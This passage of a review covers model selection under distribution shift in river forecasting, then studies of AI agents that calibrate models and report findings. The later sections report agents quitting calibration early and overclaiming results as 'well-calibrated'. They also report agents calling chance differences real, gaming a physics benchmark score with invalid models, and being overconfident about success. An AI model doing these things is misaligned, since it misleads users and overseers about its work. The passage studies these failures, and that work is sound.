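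Prediction intervals based on the spread of the trees' predictions have the same fault. The interval around a linear regression widens away from the data, but by the right amount only if the relationship stays linear. In both cases, the width is calculated on the assumption that the model still applies.

Comparing different kinds of model helps reveal a failure only if the models fail differently. Nearly all the downscaling methods trained on past climate underestimated future warming, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate. Wide disagreement is still a useful warning, but close agreement in an unfamiliar region or regime is weak evidence that the models are right.

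### Comparing two batches of data

The area of applicability checks each place or day separately. A two-sample shift test compares a batch of target inputs with a batch from the calibration data and estimates how likely a difference that large would be if both came from the same distribution. It can therefore detect a run of dry days even when no single day is unusual.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one variable in the calibration and target data. If 40% of the calibration days but only 15% of the target days are colder than 10°C, the gap at that temperature is 0.25. The test finds the largest such gap across all temperatures. With many variables, some gaps will look large by chance, so each variable's test needs stronger evidence to count as a real difference.

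In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of applying such tests to images, which contain too many pixels to test one by one. They first reduced each image to a smaller set of numbers. The best method used the output of a classifier already trained on the original data. Any reduction can lose the difference that matters, though they thought this unlikely unless someone had designed the shift to escape detection.

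Software can now build the test itself. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, used AutoGluon, one of the AutoML systems that also choose prediction models, in four steps:

1. Label every calibration row 1 and every target row 0, then set aside half of each batch.
2. Let AutoML train a model on the remaining rows to predict the label.
3. Run the model on the rows set aside, and subtract its average output for the target rows from its average output for the calibration rows.
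4. Shuffle those outputs between the two groups many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

If 4 of 999 shuffles produce a difference that large, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005, and the batches very probably differ. Kübler and colleagues proved that a model with the smallest possible squared error in step 2 also maximizes the test's power to detect a difference, so users can train the model with ordinary AutoML software. They can also see what has changed by looking at the rows with the highest and lowest outputs.

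The test assumes that the rows are independent, but consecutive days of weather are not. One hot summer supplies about 90 similar rows, and shuffling them individually treats them as 90 separate pieces of evidence, so the test would raise too many alarms on river data. Shuffling whole years would be safer, but few rivers have enough years of data for that to work well.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the inputs differ. For a projection of the 2090s, we already know that they do, and the useful question is whether the difference makes the model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggested finding the rows that look most typical of the target, measuring the right answers for them, and checking the model on those. For a river, this might mean sending a team to measure the flow on a few unusual days. A few measurements chosen this way could be more useful than a very small p-value.

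### A change the inputs don't show

All checks on inputs miss a concept shift, as when new wells cut a river's flow by a third while the weather stays the same.

| | Rain | Simulated flow | Measured flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wells | 900 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm |
| After the wells | 900 mm | 300 mm | 200 mm |

Without the last column, the two rows are identical, so the dissimilarity index is 0, a shift test finds no difference, and the members of an ensemble agree as closely as before. But the model now overestimates the flow by half, and only a flow measurement or outside knowledge, such as a register of new wells, could reveal the error.

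### Estimating accuracy without new measurements

If the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, users can estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions from old measurements. The standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a river model is acceptably close to the measured flow on 90% of wet days and 60% of dry days. If 80% of the calibration days were wet, the model was acceptably close on 84% of them overall. If only 30% of the target days are wet, the estimate falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%, or 69%. This estimate is more useful than a shift alarm because it shows how much the change in weather affects accuracy.

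Importance weighting requires enough dry days in the old data and dry days at the target that behave like the old ones. It also requires inputs that mean what they used to. A rain gauge can read zero for a month because there was no rain or because leaves blocked it. Importance weighting treats both as dry months, although the river falls only in the first case.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, separates these two sources of change. Its main example is a model predicting which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can drop because customers have lost interest or because the software failed to match them to their listening records and filled in zeros. The paper compares importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new case to an old one and assumes that the inputs have changed but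 the right answer has not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of events that the model caught.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Record-keeping | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

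Each method is accurate only when its assumption holds. When both things changed, each method did worse than assuming that the model performed as before.

The proposed remedy is to reproduce the changes in old data with known outcomes. Engineers use the system's logs to see what has broken, for example how many records failed to match, and create the same faults in the old data. They then weight the old cases to resemble the current customers, using only inputs that the faults did not affect. They run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

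In tests on twelve TableShift tasks with missing data, this method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. Assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score for a loan-default model with missing data. The researchers created the faults themselves, and in most of the tests they assumed that engineers had correctly identified every one.

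The method also missed a steep drop in performance in week 8 of a twelve-week example with the subscription model, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults did not cause the drop, and reproducing the known changes did not reveal it. Its cause is unknown, but a change in the relation between listening and cancelling would have produced this kind of miss. The true outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a real company would have had a reassuring estimate for more than a month before it could discover the drop.

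Running the same procedure on the rejected candidates as well as the chosen model would give a rough estimate of selection regret before any new outcomes arrive. The paper does not test this, and the estimate would depend on the same assumptions.

### When measurements arrive late

When outcomes do arrive, the simplest check is to compare them with the predictions. Doing this repeatedly creates a statistical problem, because someone who runs a standard test every week for years will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows for this. Its user sets a tolerance, meaning an increase in error small enough to ignore. The software then works as follows:

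1. Calculate an upper limit for the model's true error rate on the original data.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower limit for its error rate at the target.
3. Give a warning if the lower limit at the target exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerance.

Suppose the original upper limit is 11% and the tolerance is 5 points, so the warning triggers when the lower limit rises above 16%. If the model is now wrong in 25% of cases, the lower limit might still be only 10% after 100 outcomes, because a sample that small could reflect bad luck. After 1,000 outcomes it might reach 20%, which triggers the warning. The user can set the chance of ever getting a false alarm to, say, 5%, no matter how many times the software checks.

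This test gives no warning for harmless shifts and detects harmful ones whatever their cause, including the wells. It takes time, though, and the model may do a lot of damage before enough outcomes arrive. It can also be slow when trouble starts late, because it averages over all the outcomes so far, so a bad month may not show up after three good years. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time step and giving a warning when any of the tests does.

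The method is an imperfect fit for river forecasts. It needs errors with a fixed maximum, but the squared error in a flood has no obvious limit. A hydrologist could instead count the days on which the forecast is off by more than 30%. The guarantee also assumes independent cases, but errors on consecutive days are usually similar. The test can't start in an ungauged basin until someone installs a gauge.

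Monitoring only the chosen model would reveal a loss of accuracy but not how much of it is regret. To measure regret, the software would also have to keep running the rejected candidates and score them on the same new measurements. This takes little computation for most river models, and it would show whether to switch to another candidate or look for a new model.

### Is Google's flood forecasting ready for use?

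A check can also give false reassurance because of how its designers count successes. *When are AI models ready for deployment* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers build a model by good practice, evaluate it, test it in the setting where people will use it, and only then deploy it. The evaluation should use scores that match what users need, show how far the results depend on the developers' own choices, and compare the model with the best system already in use. Independent reviewers should check every step.

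They applied the framework to Google's global system, which provides flood forecasts in more than 80 countries, including for ungauged basins. Nearing and colleagues had introduced the system in 2024 and reported that it was reliable for extreme floods. Li and colleagues re-examined those results in 5,065 gauged basins and questioned four choices behind them:

- The evaluation used separate flood thresholds for the simulated and the measured flow.
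- It counted a flood as correctly predicted if the two crossed their thresholds within two days of each other.
- It treated floods that occur on average once in ten years or more often as extreme.
- It compared the system with only one other, GloFAS.

The first choice matters when a model's floods are consistently too small. Suppose the ten-year flood on a river is 1,000 cubic metres per second in the measurements but 700 in the simulation. If the river reaches 1,050 and the model gives 750, the evaluation counts this as a success because each flow exceeds its own threshold, although the simulated flow is nearly 30% too low. Li and colleagues instead used the measured threshold for both and required the flood to occur on the predicted day. The table compares the two ways of counting, using combined results from all the basins.

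| Average time between floods of this size | Floods missed: original / strict | Warnings that were false: original / strict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% / 94% | 68% / 93% |
| 50 years | 79% / 95% | 79% / 98% |
| 100 years | 86% / 94% | 83% / 99% |

These results are for the current day, and forecasts several days ahead would normally be worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the claim that the system is ready for operational warnings. They are criticizing the evaluation, not the use of LSTMs for flood forecasting.

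The strict count probably understates how useful the warnings are. It treats a flood predicted one day late as both a miss and a false alarm. Separate thresholds are also an accepted way to correct a model whose predictions are always too low, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a user who knows about the bias can still learn something from its warnings. The figures for 100-year floods rest on few cases, because only about 260 of the basins had one on record. But even with the original way of counting, the system is hard to call reliable, because it missed two thirds of ten-year floods and about two thirds of its warnings for them were false.

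Google's system still did better than GloFAS with either kind of threshold, so someone choosing between the two would have been right to pick it. But in many regions, emergency services use models calibrated to local rivers, which often outperform global ones. The original evaluation did not include these local models, so for a basin that has one, the comparison with GloFAS can't show whether choosing Google's system would be a mistake.

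## AI agents that choose, calibrate and judge scientific models

An AI agent can go wrong in more ways than a search by score, because it may decide which measurements to use, when to stop looking for better parameters and how to describe the result. It may stop while the model is still poor, claim more than its results support, or lack the skill to find a good model. These problems need different remedies, and a low score alone does not show which of them caused it.

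### Choosing from maps and general knowledge

To calibrate a river model, an agent needs a flow record. In *AQUAH*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) built an early system that turned a plain-language request into data downloads, a model run and a written report. In one step, a language model looked at maps of the basin and picked the gauge that best represented its natural outflow. The model was instructed to exclude any gauge on or below a reservoir, where the record reflects dam operation as well as the weather, and to check its choice for reservoirs a second time.

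Yan and colleagues ran three language models ten times on each of three basins. In a simple basin, all three found the outlet in almost every run. In a basin with competing tributaries, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right gauge nine times, GPT-4o six times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. The third basin had a gauge just below a dam, and most runs chose it. Even GPT-4o, which did best there, avoided that gauge in only 40% of its runs.

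The language models may have lacked information rather than understanding, because the maps showed terrain and drainage but did not mark the reservoirs. Either way, calibrating to that gauge would have meant fitting a rainfall model partly to dam operators' decisions. These language models are long out of date, so the figures are not a guide to current agents.

Hydrologists and another language model also graded AQUAH's reports out of 10. With each of the five language models tested, the reports scored higher for clarity than for their simulation results. The reports from the best language model overall got 7.95 for clarity and 5.60 for results, so a clear report did not mean the simulation was equally good.

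AI has had mixed results when choosing the river model itself from general knowledge. In *Does AI Understand Hydrology?*, Schultze, Eythorsson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the locations of 40 US catchments, asked it to recommend components for a river model in each, and compared its recommendations with all 78 plausible combinations. The recommended models ran but often weren't the best performers, and identical prompts produced different recommendations. These preliminary results don't include how much performance was lost. The loss may be small, since many of the structures in the AMSI benchmark scored almost alike.

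### Moving an agent's rules to another river

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Community HydroAgent*, tested whether an agent's way of choosing works on new rivers. Their flood-forecasting system has four main steps:

1. Software sorts a river's past floods into five sizes and fits a separate parameter set of the same river model to each.
2. When a storm approaches, a scoring rule finds the five most similar past floods, using the rainfall, the wetness of the basin and the starting flow.
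3. A language model studies those floods, applies rules based on forecasters' experience, and gives a likely range for the new flood's peak and another for its volume.
4. Software runs all five parameter sets and picks one whose simulated flood fits both ranges.

The software chooses among parameter sets, and the language model's ranges largely determine which one it picks. Forecasters on the research team designed the scoring for the South Yamhill River in Oregon. The system did well there, with a median KGE of 0.818 over 14 later floods. When Yang and colleagues replaced the language model's ranges with the full spread of the five similar floods, the median fell to 0.679.

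They then applied the system to two other rivers, fitting new parameter sets to local floods but keeping the scoring and the forecasters' rules. In the table, the first pick is the parameter set for the flood size that the judged range implies, and the final pick is the set chosen in step 4. A peak counts as a hit if it lies inside the judged range or misses it by at most 5%.

| | Peaks that count as hits | Median KGE, first pick | Median KGE, final pick |
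|---|---|---|---|
| Smith River, California (humid) | 12 of 21 | 0.633 | 0.561 |
| Mission River, Texas (semi-arid) | 0 of 8 | −1.591 | −1.170 |

On the Smith River, the final pick did worse than the first. The first pick was one of the candidates, so a perfect selector would have had a median of at least 0.633, and the selection regret is at least 0.07. On the Mission River, both medians are far below −0.41, the score for simply predicting the average flow. The river model suits humid basins, so transfer loss probably explains much of this, but it is unclear from the medians whether another parameter set would have done better. The system still ran to completion and produced forecasts for both rivers.

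Its choices were also unreliable for the largest flood on record in Oregon. That flood, in 1996, had nearly twice the peak of any other there, and all five language models tested underestimated it. Repeated runs could also give different results. When Yang and colleagues ran the 14 floods ten times with GPT-5.4, it chose the same parameter set every time for seven of them, but for one of the others the KGE was 0.67 in some runs and −0.05 in others.

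Newer language models did not clearly help. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the 14 floods with eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models' typical KGE ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.4. The rules and the stock of past floods may limit this system more than the language model does.

### Twenty rounds to calibrate a river

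Yang and colleagues' agent picks from parameter sets that software has already fitted. *HydroAgent*, an unrelated project with a similar name, tested whether agents can do the fitting themselves. Li and colleagues gave nine agents the rainfall, the measured flow, a table of permitted parameter values and a terminal for running CREST, a model that US forecasters use for flash floods. Each agent had 20 rounds of up to ten simulations per basin and was scored on its best NSE. For comparison, an experienced hydrologist calibrated the same basins using a statistical sampling program.

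The paper gives full results for one of its four basins, where the hydrologist's reference NSE was 0.85.

| Agent | Best NSE | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.754 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.749 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.729 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.627 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.613 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.159 | 1 |
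| GPT-5 | −0.189 | 3 |

The abstract gives −0.16 to 0.75 as the range of the agents' mean scores across all four basins. But the results section reports those values for this basin alone, and even here GPT-5 scored slightly below −0.16. The abstract therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is. On the other three basins, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 generally scored highest, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 never scored above zero. Only Opus 4.7 reached the hydrologist's reference, and only on the largest basin.

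The agents could see the flow they were trying to match, about two months of it per basin, and were scored on those same months, so there is no separate target and no transfer loss. The gap of about 0.10 between the best agent and the hydrologist is selection regret among parameter sets, because a better set existed and the agent did not find it. The benchmark does not test whether the agents' parameters would work in another year or another basin. Li and colleagues also warn that a sample of four US basins is "too small to defend cross-regime generalization".

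The comparison is less direct because the hydrologist used a sampling program. Such programs often run thousands of simulations, whereas an agent could run at most 200 per basin. Giving an ordinary optimiser the same 200 simulations would show how much the agents' reasoning adds to trial and error.

### Stopping early or lacking skill

GPT-5.4 stopped after the first of its 20 rounds with an NSE of −0.159, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by predicting the average flow. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also stopped after one or two rounds, when their scores could still have improved a lot. Li and colleagues think training has taught some language models to finish early.

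The paper describes the link between rounds used and NSE as tight, but the correlation across the nine agents in the table is only about 0.6. Opus 4.6 used all 20 rounds, and its NSE was only 0.04 higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used one. It is also unclear whether using more rounds raises NSE, because an agent that doesn't know what to change next has little reason to continue. Making every agent use all 20 rounds would help test this.

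Better evidence comes from a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which Li and colleagues trained in two stages. They first trained it to imitate recorded calibrations, then had it practise with CREST and rewarded it for raising the NSE. The table gives the best NSE at each stage, with the number of simulations in brackets.

| Basin area | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and practice |
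|---|---|---|---|
| 329 km² | 0.65 (13) | −17.53 (1) | 0.68 (12) |
| 2,033 km² | −0.15 (16) | 0.58 (4) | 0.40 (14) |
| 3,209 km² | 0.34 (15) | 0.07 (1) | 0.65 (13) |
| 40,792 km² | −1.41 (13) | −2.27 (1) | −0.84 (17) |

After imitation training, the model ran only one simulation in three of the basins and scored worse in all three than before training. It had learned the form of a calibration but not to run more simulations after the first. After practice, it again made repeated attempts, and its scores in those basins rose above their starting values. Stopping early may not explain the whole loss, because training also changed the parameter values the model proposed, but a drop from 0.65 to −17.53 shows how bad the result of a single guess can be.

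More attempts did not fix every failure. On the largest basin, the fully trained model ran 17 simulations and still scored −0.84, which looks like weak skill, while Opus 4.7 matched the hydrologist. Li and colleagues also report that the nine agents often recognised that the simulated flow fell wrongly after a flood, but then adjusted how water moves along the channel instead of how the soil stores and leaks it. The strongest agents used all their rounds and still made this mistake, so more rounds alone are unlikely to fix it.

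An agent can also misjudge a result it has measured correctly. The sample diagnosis that calls an NSE of 0.2248 "well-calibrated" also describes a timing error of 32 hours as "minimal". It reports a simulated peak of 374.93 and an observed peak of 622.97, so the simulated peak is about 40% too low. The diagnosis overclaims, because its verdict contradicts its own measurements. This is only one printed example, and studies of self-assessment would be needed to show how often agents overclaim.

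### Differences that could be chance

Fang and colleagues measured how often an agent's conclusions go beyond its results. They gave the coding agent Codex, running the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, four open questions:

- how to improve a neural river model called SWAN in basins not used in training;
- how to use a reservoir's releases to simulate the flow below its dam;
- how the number and mix of training basins affect an LSTM;
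- whether recent flow measurements work better as an input to an LSTM or as a correction to its memory.

The agent received data and, for two of the questions, existing model code. It made the research decisions itself and worked on every question in three set-ups: with its ordinary tools, with HydroMind's modelling tools added, and with a written research procedure added as well. Each of the 12 experiments ended with a list of findings. Findings that one model or method was better than, worse than or similar to another counted as claims.

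Fang and colleagues checked each claim by recomputing the difference from the saved predictions and by reading the code to see what it had compared. A claim failed if either check contradicted it.

| | Ordinary tools | Modelling tools added | Tools and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims that failed | 7 of 23 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 41 (5%) |
| Flow below the dam | 6 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
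| Recent flow measurements | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 14 |
| Other two questions | 0 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 22 |

In all 13 failed claims, the agent presented a difference as real when it was within random variation. In one case, it reported that a method had lowered the average error by 0.033 mm per hour, but the uncertainty was large enough to account for the whole improvement. Only one of the 13 also had a coding fault, a comparison between the wrong groups. In ten, the agent had not run any statistical test or set any rule for how large a difference had to be to count.

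This type of error matters for model selection because if a report calls one of two nearly tied models better, readers have a reason to use that model elsewhere, where the two may differ greatly.

None of the failures came from the question about basins not used in training. That is mildly encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether the winning model would keep its lead in a new region. The study measures whether an agent reports its comparisons honestly and carefully, by checking whether its claims match the experiment's own predictions. A claim could pass that check and still be false in basins outside the experiment.

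### Criteria written before the results

HydroMind's research procedure makes the agent write a research design before it runs any model. The agent also wrote down in advance what a result had to achieve to count as a finding in all four experiments that used the procedure, and in none of the eight that didn't.

For the question about recent flow measurements, one method had to beat the other by a median NSE of at least 0.01, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The KGE results had to agree, and the share of missed flood peaks could rise by no more than 0.02. The agent then ran significance tests for 13 of its 14 accuracy comparisons on this question, and none of its claims failed. In the other two set-ups, it tested none of its 13 accuracy comparisons on the same question for significance. Across all four questions, 48% of such claims had statistical support with ordinary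 tools, 53% with the modelling tools and 83% with the procedure.

Setting a threshold first removes the temptation to treat whatever difference appears as large enough. It also lets a reader check that the agent did not adjust the standard to suit the result. The modelling tools alone did not have this effect. They saved the settings and predictions of every run, so a reader could trace each number, but a difference between those numbers could still be due to chance.

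The procedure also required the agent to record changes to its plans. While working on SWAN, the agent found a training set-up that improved the validation score, then noticed that the training and validation years overlapped. It discarded the result, separated the years again and recorded why. An ordinary search by validation score would have kept that set-up.

A criterion fixed in advance is a safeguard only for the claims it covers. For the dam question, the agent's criterion required the simulated water to balance almost exactly but set no minimum improvement in accuracy. Both claims that failed under the procedure came from this question, and neither had statistical support.

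The fall from 30% to 5% depends heavily on the dam experiment, which produced six of the seven failures with ordinary tools. Without it, the failure rates are 1 in 14, 2 in 16 and 0 in 36, and these numbers are too small and uneven to show a steady improvement. The agent also made about twice as many claims under the procedure, mostly on questions where few claims failed in any set-up. Fang and colleagues, who developed HydroMind, ran each combination only once, with one language model. The procedure also added regular written reviews of the work, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the advance criteria.

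### High scores for models that do not do the job

A statistical test would not reveal that a model's high score, though real, does not measure what the researchers want. Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues studied this problem in *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), using data from a dark-matter detector. The task was to develop a model that recovers a known signal from noisy readings. They compared two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with four versions of their own system, SIDERIUS, which splits the work into steps such as proposing, checking and training a model. Codex and SIDERIUS used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

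A model counted as valid only if it used permitted information to recover the signal from the readings it received. Invalid models either produced nearly constant output or got their scores without recovering the signal. During its run, every agent had access to a simple automatic check for nearly constant output. Afterwards, a language model carried out a stricter review, and experts checked its labels.

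| System | Models proposed | Valid | Best score, all models | Best score, valid models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 272 | 2.6% | 14.39 | −0.66 |
| Codex | 488 | 1.6% | 14.74 | −0.65 |
| SIDERIUS, fixed steps | 36 | 36.1% | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| SIDERIUS, fixed steps and data analysis | 33 | 48.5% | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| SIDERIUS, flexible steps | 47 | 63.8% | 2.79 | 2.74 |
| SIDERIUS, flexible steps and data analysis | 180 | 2.2% | 6.25 | −0.31 |

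The three runs with the highest overall scores had the lowest scores when only valid models were counted. Codex ranked first by raw score, but the flexible version of SIDERIUS ranked first among valid models. A perfect reconstruction of the signal would score 10.11, so a score above 14 was a clear sign that something was wrong. NSE has no equivalent warning sign, because no simulation can score above 1.

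The automatic check missed 616 of the 733 models that the later, stricter review found to have earned their scores improperly. An agent that can see a check can search for models that pass it, just as it searches for a high score, so Ma and colleagues hid the rules of the stricter review during the runs.

The gap between 63.8% and 1.6% is large, but the first figure comes from the best of four SIDERIUS versions and the second from a general agent, and each system ran only once. Adding a data-analysis step to the flexible version reduced its valid share to 2.2%, about the same as the general agents'. Ma and colleagues suggest that knowing more about the data may have helped the agent find more ways to raise the score, but they haven't tested this. They also refined the review's rules on the same runs they then judged, so the review's accuracy on new runs is unknown.

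The problem may depend on the task as much as on the agent. Ma and colleagues also used the fixed-step version on three other physics tasks, including estimating the masses of merging black holes from gravitational waves. Three of the 45 models failed an automatic check for nearly constant output, and the later reviews found no improper scoring in any completed model. Ma and colleagues did not run Codex or Claude Code on these tasks, so we don't know whether a general agent would have done as well.

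## Whether AI agents recognise the limits of their methods

An agent that applies a river model in the wrong climate can still avoid a silent failure if it realises the problem and says so. This takes several skills, which researchers have mostly tested one at a time, and on software, data analysis and general questions rather than on rivers. Suppose an agent chose its model on wet basins and a user now wants flows for a dry one. To handle this well, the agent has to:

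1. notice that the dry basin differs from the calibration basins in a way that matters;
2. predict roughly how much accuracy the model will lose there;
3. switch to a better method, or decline to answer;
4. tell the user.

An agent can complete any of these steps and still fail at the next. For example, it might remark that the basin is unusually dry and then run the same model anyway. Switching to a better candidate reduces selection regret. Telling the user does not make the simulation more accurate, but it lets them know that accuracy may have suffered, even when no candidate would have done well.

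### Noticing that the records describe a different situation

The closest test of whether AI agents notice the limits of their methods uses records shaped by past decisions. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, the code should predict how likely a child is to be the subject of another report if workers do not investigate the current one. But the records also include children whose families were investigated and received services, which may have changed whether they were reported again.

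For example, suppose workers investigated 80% of high-risk families, and 10% of those had another report, compared with 50% of the high-risk families that workers left alone. Suppose also that workers investigated no low-risk families, and 20% of those had another report. A model trained on all the records would estimate the risk for high-risk families as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%, and so rank low-risk families as more urgent. A validation score would not reveal the mistake, because the held-back records reflect the same past decisions.

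One remedy is to train the model only on families that workers did not investigate. This works if those families resemble investigated families with the same recorded features, and if they include every kind of family the model has to make predictions about.

Each request described the problem, explained the data columns and gave ten example rows. The table shows the results for requests that gave no hint about past decisions. Zhang and Coston tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

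| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models: code handles the problem | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models: code handles the problem | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models: explanation mentions it, code does not handle it | 57% | 40% | 14% |
| Five newer models: neither | 20% | 58% | 8% |

In child welfare, the newer models showed some awareness of the problem in about 80% of responses but dealt with it in only 23%. In healthcare, most responses showed no awareness, although the problem has the same structure in all three settings. Success in one setting therefore does not reliably predict success in another.

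The test is somewhat harsh, because without a hint the models had to infer which risk the user wanted. Predicting what happens under existing practice can be a reasonable task, and some responses included an explicit statement that their code did this. The models also wrote code from a short description, whereas an agent could have explored the full dataset before choosing a method.

Many tests of data-analysis agents would miss this kind of error. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to test hypotheses, points out that existing benchmarks check whether the code runs and whether the final answer or accuracy is right, but not whether the statistical procedure is valid for the data. Its own benchmark, P-Bench, compares agents' work with reference analyses of real scientific data. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) grades coding mistakes separately from unjustified assumptions,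 such as assuming without evidence that a series is stationary (that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time). A long drought in a river record could violate that assumption.

### Predicting success before, during and after a task

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. An agent's success is harder to predict because it depends on many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 100 software tasks and had separate copies of the same language models estimate the chance of success. These copies could read the code but not run the tests, so, like a forecaster in an ungauged basin, they had no measured result to check their estimates against.

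| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

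Every model's predicted success rate was at least twice its actual rate, both before the work and in the ordinary review afterwards. Seeing the finished work could make an estimate less accurate. On one task, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it would need the exact name of a browser setting and had no reference to look it up in. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking solution, which failed.

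The agents' confidence fell as they worked, but it fell about as much on tasks they eventually solved as on tasks they failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned some attempts that were going to succeed.

The estimates were too high, and they also did little to separate solved tasks from failed ones. The chance that a solved task had a higher estimate than a failed one was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 in the ordinary review, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Agreement between the models was not a sign of accuracy, just as it was not for the downscaling methods that all underestimated warming. Before starting, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

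Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them almost equally on solved and failed tasks. This corrected general optimism but barely helped distinguish failed tasks from solved ones. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed tasks, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match known outcomes almost eliminated its average calibration error. But the rescaling is reliable only on tasks similar to those used to fit it. Suppose it converts an estimate of 73% to 35%. If the agent also estimates 73% on unfamiliar tasks but succeeds only 10% of the time, the rescaled estimate will still be 35%. The experiment did not compare familiar with unfamiliar tasks, so it can't show whether agents become less confident on unfamiliar ones.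 The language models tested are also several releases old.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

Training can make an agent's confidence more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. At every step, the agent stated its chance c of eventually completing the task. Part of its reward was

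1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.79 on average if it always states 30%, but only 0.43 if it always states 90%. Overstating its chances therefore costs it reward.

On recorded attempts, training raised the chance that the agent was more confident at a step from a successful attempt than at a step from a failed one, from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Much of this gain could come from trivial cues, since a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of those cues, the trained agent still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained agent scored close to chance.

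Hathidara also trained the agent while it was acting in the household simulation. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did no worse at the tasks. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In model selection, the first skill would roughly correspond to knowing that a basin is difficult for every candidate model, and the second to knowing that the chosen model is the wrong one. An agent could therefore learn to predict transfer loss but still be poor at detecting its own regret.

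In the tests on recordings, Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so the results do not show whether an agent that learned caution in a household would also be cautious in a shop.

### Declining to answer

A model may recognise that it lacks information and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured recognition and abstention separately. They gave language models questions with a necessary fact missing, and used another language model to check whether each model's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the gap. Without special training, the models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions.

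They then trained two open models on such questions. Training raised the share that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined from 21.1% to 63.6%, but it recognised the gap in 77.8%. It therefore answered at least 14% of the questions despite recognising the gap. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figure was at least 12%.

Gu and colleagues propose training models to write down whether a question is answerable before they start solving it, and rewarding them for acting on that judgement. Models lose a point for declining an answerable question, which discourages them from refusing everything. After this training, the models declined nearly every time they had recognised missing information. But the training can't help when a model doesn't notice that information is missing.

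How often models decline also depends on why a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found nearly perfect results on one set of questions that nobody can yet answer, but almost no correct refusals on a medical set. Further training generally made models better at declining, except on questions that left out necessary context. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a model that has learned to write "I don't know". The paper's version of the benchmark has 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and every dataset includes answerable questions to detect models that refuse too readily.

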